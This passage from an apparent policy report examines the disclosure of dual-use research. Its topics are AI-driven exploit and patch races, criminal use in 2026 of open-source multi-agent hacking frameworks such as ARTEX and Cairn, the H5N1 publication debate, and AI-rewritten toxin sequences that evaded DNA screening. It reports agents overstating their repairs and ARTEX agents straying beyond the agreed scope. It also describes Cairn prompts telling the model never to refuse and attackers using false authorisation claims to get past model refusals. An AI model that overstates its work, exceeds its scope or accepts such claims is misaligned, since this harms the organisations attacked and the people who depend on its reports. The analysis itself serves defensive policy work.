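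One lasting advantage of Fortra's gate was that unlicensed copies were illegal. In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, obtained a US court order against infrastructure that used cracked copies, partly on copyright grounds. Microsoft linked ransomware spread with such copies to more than 68 attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of that week. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could observe had fallen by 80% in two years. Some criminals had moved to rival tools by then, so the fall in attacks was presumably smaller. An open tool's developer has much weaker legal grounds for such action, since an open-source licence already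 lets everyone copy the tool.

These precedents may understate what an AI agent adds. Happe, Cito and Wachter, in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), point out that Metasploit widened access to exploits, but its list of attacks stayed fixed and its user still chose the target. An agent is open-ended in what it does, what damage it may cause, and who can use it. They conclude that attackers will benefit more in the short term, but they base this on costs and skills and did not measure it. They also warn that requiring a person to approve each step only prevents accidents, because a malicious user will approve the attack or, if the code is open, can delete the approval step.

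### AI and the time left to patch

AI affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. Ozment listed shared tools first among the reasons why two people find the same flaw, and many people can now use the same few models to search the same code. That raises p and strengthens the case for reporting a flaw quickly. But faster exploit writing also raises C_public, the harm that follows publication, and weakens the case for publishing details before users have the patch. Together, these changes leave less time to keep a flaw secret and less time to install the fix.

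After audits with OpenAI and Google models, researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Word leaked before the emergency fixes appeared on 21 October 2026. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. Within five days attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, although SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. The 2003 honeypots averaged 16 days, but that average covers ordinary flaws as well as famous ones, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

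Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, are struggling with volume as well as speed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 entries marked as fixed, or about 4%, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't record. Even so, a 90-day deadline works only if someone has time to act on the report. Applying it to thousands of flaws in volunteer-run projects would make many of them public before they were fixed, and at the sort of busy time when Mitra and Ransbotham found disclosure most harmful.

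AI could relieve this by writing the patches too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues gave AI agents paired tasks, exploiting a flaw and repairing the same one, in five private software environments. No solutions were public, so the agents could not look up an answer. Average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, the average repair score was zero.

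The researchers also used 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 |

An attack counted as successful here if it visibly triggered the flaw, usually by crashing the program, which is still short of taking over a computer. A repair counted if it stopped that visible effect, which is also an easy test to pass. In separate tests on the private software, another exploit still worked in 92 of the 524 cases where a change had stopped the original one. Agents also overstated their work, earning less than full marks in 9 of the 12 records where they reported a complete repair of private software.

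In the most dramatic result, attacking and defending agents took turns, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result needs the most caution, because the attacker could read each patch and also won whenever a repair broke the program, and the rounds came from continuing sessions rather than 117 separate trials. The study doesn't establish that AI favours attackers in general, and its cryptographic tasks favoured repair. It does suggest that one successful test may not be enough for a maintainer to accept an AI-written patch.

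Heldt and colleagues withheld the private software, exploits, patches and agents' logs, and published anonymised results with the scripts that produce their tables. They had told the vendors about the real flaws, which remained unpatched. Their other reason for secrecy is that future models may learn the tasks and answers in training if these become public, and a high score will then no longer demonstrate ability. The same reason applies to swarm benchmarks. They offer researchers controlled access to the withheld material.

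### When there is nobody to patch

Some of the weaknesses a swarm simulator reveals fit this disclosure system well. If agents evade bans because one platform checks new accounts badly, that platform is the vendor and can patch the flaw by improving its checks. But colluding agents also exploit people's habit of trusting apparent majorities, which no company can patch.

In Rescorla's model, the harm after disclosure rises and then fades as people install the patch. Without a patch, the harm may not fade, because defences against a swarm can lose their effect as the agents adapt. This is a reason for more caution about releasing a working attack. But p, the chance that others will make the same discovery independently, is probably high for the general idea of a colluding swarm, which many groups have already had, so keeping that idea secret would achieve little.

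The closest precedent may be Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in processors that several teams discovered independently and that no single company could fix. Google Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for them, one of ten exceptions it has made in more than 2,000 cases. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports beyond the vendor because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary decisions about who gets included. Ozment describes a model by Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues in which no disclosure policy can guarantee that every affected vendor will release a fix.

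Researchers with a new result about collusion could still tell three groups before publishing it, each of which can make different changes. Social networks and marketplaces can see how accounts interact. They could look for groups that repeatedly support each other's posts, slow down new accounts that message many strangers, or stop a burst of comments from pushing a post back into people's feeds. In MAFF-Bench, such bursts helped the DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters reach more victims.

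Model developers can search their traffic for the prompts and working patterns of a particular harness and close the accounts using it. They can also train later models to refuse such roles. Neither measure affects copies of open-weight models that people already run on their own machines, and the two fraud simulators worked well with such models.

Banks can see a scam victim's payment whichever model wrote the messages, even though they never see the conversation. They can delay a first transfer to an unfamiliar account, ask the customer about it, and freeze accounts that collect money from many victims. British banks have a direct reason to heed warnings about scams, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Schneier found that software companies lacked this incentive. However,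 banks can do nothing about a swarm that spreads political lies without asking for money.

None of these groups can report that the problem is fixed, so a publication deadline can't depend on a fix. A research team could instead give each group recorded attacks to test its defences against, announce that it has shared them, as Project Zero now does for software flaws, and set a date for publishing the rest. A 90-day delay would protect people only if the recipients had done more than acknowledge the email and had agreed what they would test or change in that time.

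## Open-source hacking agents and their use by criminals in 2026

In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 posted ARTEX on GitHub. ARTEX directs a team of AI agents to break into computers, and criminals were using it by August. ARTEX and three other free offensive agent frameworks, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, are the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when somebody publishes multi-agent attack software without restrictions. The results are hard to interpret because the models that drive these tools improved during the same months and most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against the tools.

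### Who published the frameworks

All four developers said their tools were for penetration testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), Autumn-27 said that ARTEX was for authorised tests within a defined scope. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Greig also dates the release to August, which would leave almost no time between publication and the first misuse.

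A China-based developer known as Ed1s0nZ released CyberStrikeAI in late 2025. Its GitHub page told people to use it only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). PentAGI, from a group called VXControl, has been public since early 2025. Cairn was running on servers visible from the internet before June 2026. Cairn's standard prompts tell the model never to refuse a task, which is equally useful to authorized testers and intruders.

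Two tools from 2025 had already raised the same worry. HexStrike AI lets an ordinary language model operate more than a hundred existing security programs. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that members of criminal forums were discussing HexStrike AI and claiming success with it within days after new flaws in Citrix network equipment were announced. Villager, published by a Chinese group called Cyberspike, had about 10,000 downloads in its first two months. The researchers who drew attention to it feared that criminals would adopt it as they had adopted Cobalt Strike, but had not tied it to an attack.

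| Framework | Public since | First reported misuse |
|---|---|---|
| PentAGI | Early 2025 | Named in official warnings by November 2026 |
| HexStrike AI | Mid-2025 | September 2025, from claims on criminal forums |
| Villager | July 2025 | None confirmed by September 2025 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Late 2025 | By March 2026, against Fortinet firewalls |
| Cairn | Before June 2026 | August 2026 |
| ARTEX | July 2026 | August 2026 |

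The last column gives the date when investigators noticed misuse or the date they traced it back to, so the real gaps between release and misuse may be shorter. The table also leans towards tools that criminals misused. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* covers Strix, Nebula and T3MP3ST alongside PentAGI, but those three are not among the examples in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Some published frameworks may attract few criminals and so never prompt a warning.

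### How the agents work together

The user gives the agents a target and a goal. According to *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), the agents then draw up plans, look for weaknesses and try possible ways in. They share what they find and change their approach when something fails, so they can run day and night with little supervision.

Cairn works in a loop. The model reviews the facts it has confirmed so far, then chooses and carries out one action, and the framework stores the result as a new fact. These stored facts resemble the shared lessons in MultiAgent4Collusion.

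ARTEX has no built-in model, so its users connect one. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on the copies attackers controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models were used most because they were capable and cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing.

The attackers whom Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 caught using Cairn added a preamble stating that every job was authorised, and each operation produced a file declaring that a client had approved it. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that neither DeepSeek's models nor Zhipu's GLM refused. The attackers' false declaration uses much the same words as the warning on CyberStrikeAI's page, and a model has no way to check whether a claim of authorisation is true.

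### What attackers did with them

Five investigations give figures for individual campaigns. CrowdStrike followed a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. Microsoft followed a group aligned with the Chinese state that had compromised ConnectWise, a supplier of business software. Unit 42 examined Cairn operations run from a server in Hong Kong. NorForge, another security company, found a Chinese-speaking hacker attacking online shops. Reuters first reported that case, and Dupré (2026) retold it in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*. TrendAI studied an exposed server whose operator was using CyberStrikeAI with 44 agents.

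| Investigator | Framework | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | ARTEX | More than 200 organisations in 11 days | Malware planted at 9 |
| Microsoft | ARTEX | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 cloud tenants | Access to some customers' systems |
| Unit 42 | Cairn | At least 19 organisations in 25 operations | Access or data at 10 |
| NorForge | Cairn | More than 1,200 online shops | More than 100 companies breached |
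| TrendAI | CyberStrikeAI | At least 19 organisations, 16 or more in Japan | Weaknesses checked and written up |

The success rates range from under 5% for Vapor Panda to just over half for the Cairn operations. The investigators counted different stages of an attack, and planting malware comes later than gaining access. The targets also differed, and a shop's website is usually easier to attack than a foreign ministry. Preparation varied too. One Cairn task began with a supplier's network addresses and shared passwords, which somebody must have collected beforehand.

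The cost figures may matter more than the rates. Each successful break-in by the hacker NorForge traced cost about $50 in model usage. Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran all 25 Cairn operations, with attempts against 19 organisations within two weeks. An intruder working by hand has to choose targets worth several days of effort. At $50 per break-in, even a small shop or a union is worth trying. In one operation, the agents reached more than a million member records at a US teachers' union.

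Not every break-in causes a serious loss. John Deere, one of the companies on NorForge's list, saw no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held none. Another Cairn user, however, stole payment card details.

Other reports describe attacks involving these tools but don't say how many victims there were. Google found Cairn in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector. Amazon reported that hackers used ARTEX to steal login details for AI models, then used the stolen accounts to run more attacks, with the victims paying for the computing. Kaspersky described attackers who used CyberStrikeAI inside the networks of schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, where they went from exploring a network to controlling all of it.

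### The official warnings

On 13 November, the FBI issued a notice linking ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI also said that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The three-hour figure appears to come from Microsoft's account of the ConnectWise attacks, so it probably does not independently confirm that account.

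The first version of the notice also overstated one result. The FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Six days later, Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a version with "attempted sign-ins" instead, which matches Microsoft's account.

CISA followed on 30 November with an alert that named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI and reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, sums them up as describing familiar attacks that move faster and reach further.

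On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the entire class of tools. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the bureau named no victims and announced no arrests. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) adds that people still chose the targets and supervised the runs in the campaigns documented so far.

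These warnings show that the abuse is real and reached governments, but they give little sense of its scale, because CISA doesn't separate attempts from break-ins and neither agency gives a total.

### What withdrawing the code achieved

Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, after the first reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day.

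The best data on what followed come from Intezer, a security company that counted ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the agents. Every console shows the same small browser icon, so an internet scan can find them. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after ARTEX was taken down. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared per week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 per week after the removal.

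The withdrawal didn't stop the spread, but the figures don't show that it made things worse. Subtracting one total from the other leaves 831 consoles from before the removal. Only a few dozen of those can date from August, so most of the rest probably appeared in September and the first week of October, when adoption was already climbing steeply. News of the attacks also broke around then and publicized the tool. The original project had collected perhaps 2,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval, in ten weeks. By 24 November the English copy had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks, which are copies that other users can develop separately.

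The number of consoles is also a poor measure of how many criminals use the tool. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. Many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. Half stayed reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the last week of the survey. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) had counted 1,465 hosts for the search company Censys in early November. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of those hosts also held other malicious tools. A tenth is a minimum for criminal use, since a careful criminal would keep the tools on separate machines. These surveys also miss every console behind a firewall.

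CyberStrikeAI had been public for much longer when it was withdrawn. In March 2026, after researchers had linked it to the attacks on Fortinet firewalls, David Shipley of Beauceron Security called it "irresponsible" to publish such a capable tool, in comments reprinted in his company's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the project in late September and discontinued the open version on 26 November, when it had about 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks. Independent copies were still online at the end of November.

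ThreatBook said in its statement that it ended the free version because of criminal use, and it warned people to question the safety of any copies they found. The company now offers a closed edition with more features to verified businesses only. It therefore also had a commercial reason to end the free version, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

Withdrawal may still have done some good that a count of consoles doesn't measure. Criminals no longer get improvements from the original developer, and newcomers have to choose among copies that might contain somebody else's malware. ThreatBook can also limit new features to a version with restricted access, and stolen copies of that would at least be unlawful, as they were for Cobalt Strike. These advantages apply to future versions. For the version already published, the evidence from ARTEX is very discouraging, because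 a translated copy appeared within a day and there were thousands of installations within seven weeks.

### Whether publication caused the attacks

Criminals were already getting more from AI before ARTEX was released. Anthropic scored the risk posed by people who had used AI for cyber operations over a year that ended before the release. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The models available to attackers kept improving afterwards. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that open-weight models were getting close to the abilities of the best commercial ones, and that attackers who combined them with tools such as ARTEX and Cairn were hitting organisations hard. Better models and the tools could both explain the attacks, and the attack counts don't show how much each contributed.

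A better question is what the attackers would have used instead. Unit 42 describes an attacker who connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a general-purpose framework, and gave it orders through Telegram. The agent found targets, looked up their weaknesses and began attacks unprompted, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual exploitation. So a general framework could do part of the work, but was perhaps a poor substitute for the rest, though a single case can't establish that.

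TrendAI investigated three attackers with targets in Japan, which allows a rough comparison of attacks with and without a hacking framework. Only one attacker used a framework, CyberStrikeAI. The second directed the attack personally and used a language model to plan and to write tools. The third, who had been running campaigns since January, used AI only to write scripts. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), TrendAI concluded that AI has increased how much work attackers can do, but that they still look for poorly secured systems.

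The consultancy Booz Allen asked 18 models to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. This fits Galea Curmi's finding that a better harness helps weaker models most. But if an adequate harness is cheap to build, publishing one mainly helps people who couldn't have built their own.

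How skilled the users of these tools are is less clear than the warnings suggest. The FBI states that ARTEX lets attackers with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets, but in the best documented cases the operators seem to have been skilled. The Cairn attackers had written their own additions to the framework, gathered intelligence first, and switched to a stronger DeepSeek model for targets that the weaker one had failed to compromise. Unit 42 thinks, with moderate confidence, that they were collecting intelligence in China's interest. Such a group could have managed without Cairn, though it would probably have reached fewer organisations in the same time. Novices may also be using these tools, but their failed attempts are less likely to be reported.

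CISA's finding that the frameworks leave methods unchanged is partly reassuring for defenders, because the old advice about patches and passwords still applies. The uplift may still be large, since an attacker who uses ordinary methods on 200 organisations at once can do more harm than one who spends a month on a single target. Unit 42 likewise found more exploitation but no greater complexity. NorForge's researcher, Snorre Fagerland, disagrees about the complexity and described some of the agents' solutions as beyond an unskilled hacker. Unit 42 and Fagerland may both be right, because they looked at different attackers and agents can find clever ways to exploit familiar kinds of flaws.

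The agents help less against well-defended targets because they generate a lot of suspicious traffic. In *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Zorz (2026) describes their users as trading stealth for speed. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group told Sabin that a thief may only need to take something valuable before anyone responds. Detection matters more to a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year.

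Published tools probably account for a larger share of known AI-run attacks than of all AI-run attacks, because they leave more recognisable traces. ARTEX has a distinctive icon, and the FBI notes that the word "artex" may appear in its traffic and file names, so investigators can often attribute an attack to it. A private harness leaves no such label, and an attack that uses one may be recorded as ordinary hacking.

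Better models can't explain why ARTEX, the newest of the three frameworks, had by far the most consoles, because anyone could connect the same models to PentAGI or Cairn. Something about the program or its publicity made people choose it, which suggests that it saved them effort. Nobody has measured whether they would otherwise have used another framework or not attacked at all. On balance, publication probably added to the number of attacks in the autumn of 2026, mostly by letting people who were already willing and fairly able attack many more organisations. Estimating how many attacks it added would require something like the total caseload of several incident response firms, broken down by tool and month. Hultquist says that some of those firms are turning cases away, so there are cases to count.

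### What defenders got from open code

Supporters of open tools expect defenders to run them on their own networks and fix the flaws they find. Some surely did, since many of the consoles belonged to testers. But companies have no reason to announce these fixes, and the public data cover only installations and victims.

There is better evidence that such agents are useful to authorised testers. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ARTEMIS, their multi-agent framework, with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and came second overall, behind one professional. About 18% of its reports were wrong, and it struggled with programs that need a mouse and screen. One configuration cost $18 an hour to run, against about $60 for a professional.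 The team published the code, so ARTEMIS is itself an open hacking framework. Low running costs make such agents attractive to hospitals and small firms, but they also made 1,200 shops worth attacking.

ARTEX looks less suitable for its stated purpose. Kevin Joensen of the Danish company Baldur Security tested it on the firm's own website, and the agents quickly began to consider other companies that resembled the target but were outside the agreed scope (Joensen, 2026, *ARTEX, go hack yourself*). This wouldn't matter to a criminal, but an authorised tester could end up attacking another company without its permission, which is a crime in most countries whatever the contract with the client allows.

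Joensen's main result was that a target can turn ARTEX against the person running it. A second team found much the same, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). Researchers could study the program in detail because they could run it themselves. The security company ReversingLabs similarly compared 184 builds from 11 forks to learn which behaviour remains when somebody modifies the code. This work gave defenders detection rules and a possible counter-attack. Defenders would have needed these less urgently if ARTEX had stayed private, so the benefits offset part of the harm of publication and are a weak argument for it.

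The shared icon gives some support to Paul Litvak's proposal that developers build recognisable defaults into offensive tools. It survived translation and renaming, and thousands of users kept it even though they could have replaced it in minutes. However, the count leaves out users who did replace it. ReversingLabs also saw the agents change how they identified themselves with each burst of activity and replace blocked addresses within minutes.

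### How far this applies to simulators

Anyone with a server, access to a model and the name of a target could use ARTEX on the day it was published. A fraudster would first have to adapt simulators such as MultiAgent4Collusion or MAFF-Bench to a real platform. The gap of about a month between ARTEX's publication and its abuse is therefore a poor guide to how soon criminals might misuse these simulators. It is a better guide for software that already acts on live systems, including the half of Simula's swarm-attack that tries to jailbreak commercial chatbots.

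The need for adaptation is still a weaker barrier than it might seem. Attackers extended Cairn with their own skills, and others produced a translation of ARTEX and at least 11 forks within a few months. People will evidently rework a published harness when they expect to gain from it. Whether they would expect to gain from a fraud simulator depends on what limits fraud. Hacking was limited by the operator's time, which the frameworks saved. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied already had cheap forced labour, so a swarm would save them less. A lone fraudster is short of time, like a lone hacker, and would gain more.

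Defenders would also be in a weaker position against a swarm that befriends lonely people or fakes a political majority, because no list of fixes exists for one. CISA could respond to ARTEX by telling organisations what to patch, disconnect and lock down, and most of that was advice they had already heard.

The experience with withdrawal applies almost unchanged to simulators, because it depends on how easily people copy files and hardly at all on what the agents do. A small academic project will have fewer copies in circulation than ARTEX when it is taken down. It will also have less publicity unless somebody misuses it, but misuse is the most likely reason to withdraw it.

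Misuse of a simulator could also take much longer to discover. Investigators found the abuse of ARTEX and Cairn because the tools ran on visible servers and their users left logs. A fraudster who ran a simulator's code privately could avoid both, so the lack of a known case involving MultiAgent4Collusion, which has been public a year longer than ARTEX, is only mildly reassuring.

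## Biology: the bird flu papers and the toxin-screening study

Biologists have sometimes debated the risk of misuse before publication, whereas ARTEX's developer faced that debate afterwards. In 2011 and 2012 the US government tried to keep the methods of two bird flu experiments out of scientific journals but gave up. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft published a study of AI-designed toxins, while a non-profit organisation restricted access to the dangerous parts.

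### Information hazards

Biosecurity researchers call the danger in such work an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds, including the risks of sharing specific data (such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus), sharing a general idea without details, and drawing attention to something that was already available.

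Removing the methods from a paper deals only with the first kind. Guan and colleagues left the model's name out of their worm paper, for example, but readers still learn that a free model was good enough.

Gregory Lewis and four co-authors applied the concept to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), with the bird flu papers as one of their cases. They recommend judging the hazard before the work starts and estimating how much the information would help both good and bad actors, which extends the idea of uplift to include the defenders' gain. Researchers should then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors.

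### The request to remove the methods

By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the manuscripts.

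The board's review took five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but restrict the methods and data to a limited group. The advice was not binding, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes, but NIH accepted it in December and both journals held the papers back.

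NSABB reasoned in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that health officials and attackers needed different parts of the papers. Before the papers, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Officials could prepare for a pandemic once they knew that it could, but someone who wanted to make the virus would need the details.

Supporters of full publication doubted that the two needs were so separate. Laboratories testing samples from birds, pigs and people could look for the specific mutations and give an early warning. The same details might help officials decide which strains to stockpile vaccine against. Countries where the virus was circulating also had to keep sharing samples and data, and might stop if the United States seemed to be withholding useful results. Both teams had also used well-known techniques, so an expert who read only the conclusions would have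 had some idea of how to proceed.

### Why nobody could share the missing parts

Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* recounts that *Science* and *Nature* had agreed in principle to remove parts of the papers if the US government found a way to get those parts to people with a legitimate need. The government never did. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories and health ministries qualified, and what would happen to a recipient who passed the details on. The details would probably have leaked if enough people had received them to make them useful for surveillance.

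Export controls made it harder to share details that a journal had deliberately left out. Laws that restrict the export of weapons-related technology generally exempt published research, but the omitted details could lose that exemption. An American laboratory might then need a licence to share them with a foreign one.

The Dutch government went further and required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the full manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientific paper needs a licence.

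### The board changes its mind

Flu experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned Kawaoka and Fouchier, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

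Eighteen experts had the whole manuscript of Fouchier's paper but disagreed about whether his altered viruses were both airborne and highly lethal. The majority thought that they did not appear to be, so the paper was not "immediately enabling". The minority thought that the viruses were airborne and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. Reviewers of a swarm simulator might have the same trouble deciding whether its code would work on a real platform.

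The minority also doubted the benefits. They argued that viruses in nature might not evolve along the path selected in the laboratory, and that searching for the wrong mutations could distract from those that mattered. They also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The value of the fraud simulators to defenders is similarly uncertain, because it depends on simulated victims behaving like real ones.

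Outsiders can only partly judge the reversal, because the board relied on classified material and unpublished data about the virus in the field. The lack of a secure way to share the details must also have mattered, because it ruled out the board's original compromise and left a choice between publishing the methods and suppressing them. Even the majority still called for a way to share sensitive results securely, and warned that Fouchier's paper should not include any further information that would enable an airborne and highly lethal virus.

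On 20 April the director of NIH announced that the government agreed with the board, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. No attack using either paper is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because very few people have both the ability and the wish to start a pandemic.

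### US rules since 2012

The NSABB complained that once a manuscript is finished, it is far too late to discover that the research is dangerous. US policy has since tried to identify dangerous projects before they begin.

| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal policy on dual-use research | Funding agencies review work on 15 listed agents and toxins for seven kinds of risky experiment |
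| September 2014 | Policy for research institutions | Universities and other institutions review their own projects |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Extra review before the government funds work that could create one |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One system replaces the separate reviews from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Funding pause, with a new policy due in 120 days |
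| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | A ban on federal funding for seven kinds of experiment |

President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, one day before the combined policy was due to take effect and after institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months after the White House's own deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, had told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

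The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all four earlier policies. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. These include making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so both ferret experiments would probably be ineligible today. If a project only might have such a result, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

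The policy regulates publication much more lightly than the experiments themselves. Authors must describe their precautions only if a journal asks for them, and journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure. The policy also lists an information hazard among the possible harms to society, without defining the term. Banning experiments leaves fewer dangerous methods to hide, because fewer laboratories will produce them, but society also loses whatever knowledge the experiments would have produced. The ban does not cover privately funded work, though a government working group is to look into that.

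Purely computational research stays legal and fundable unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the biological agent designed computationally. The rules therefore treat a simulation of a dangerous organism as much less risky than the organism itself. That distinction is harder to draw for attack software, which can run wherever someone installs it.

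Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, dislikes the policy's wording. He said the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of Lewis's co-authors on information hazards, expects the policy to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. According to the same report, 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would prefer spending on safer facilities and training.

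Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed NIH's guidance as pending and the affected projects as paused. Eighteen months after the executive order, many laboratories still don't know exactly how the rules replacing the old ones will work.

### Toxins that DNA screening missed

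Scientists can order custom DNA online. Many of the companies that make it use software to compare each order with known toxins and dangerous organisms. AI protein-design tools can undermine this screening by rewriting much of a protein's sequence in ways intended to preserve its shape and the part responsible for its function.

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether somebody could get a toxin past DNA suppliers' screening by rewriting its sequence. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, used open-source tools to generate thousands of rewritten versions of ricin. They worked privately with the leaders of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test the companies' screening. The altered sequences passed undetected, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

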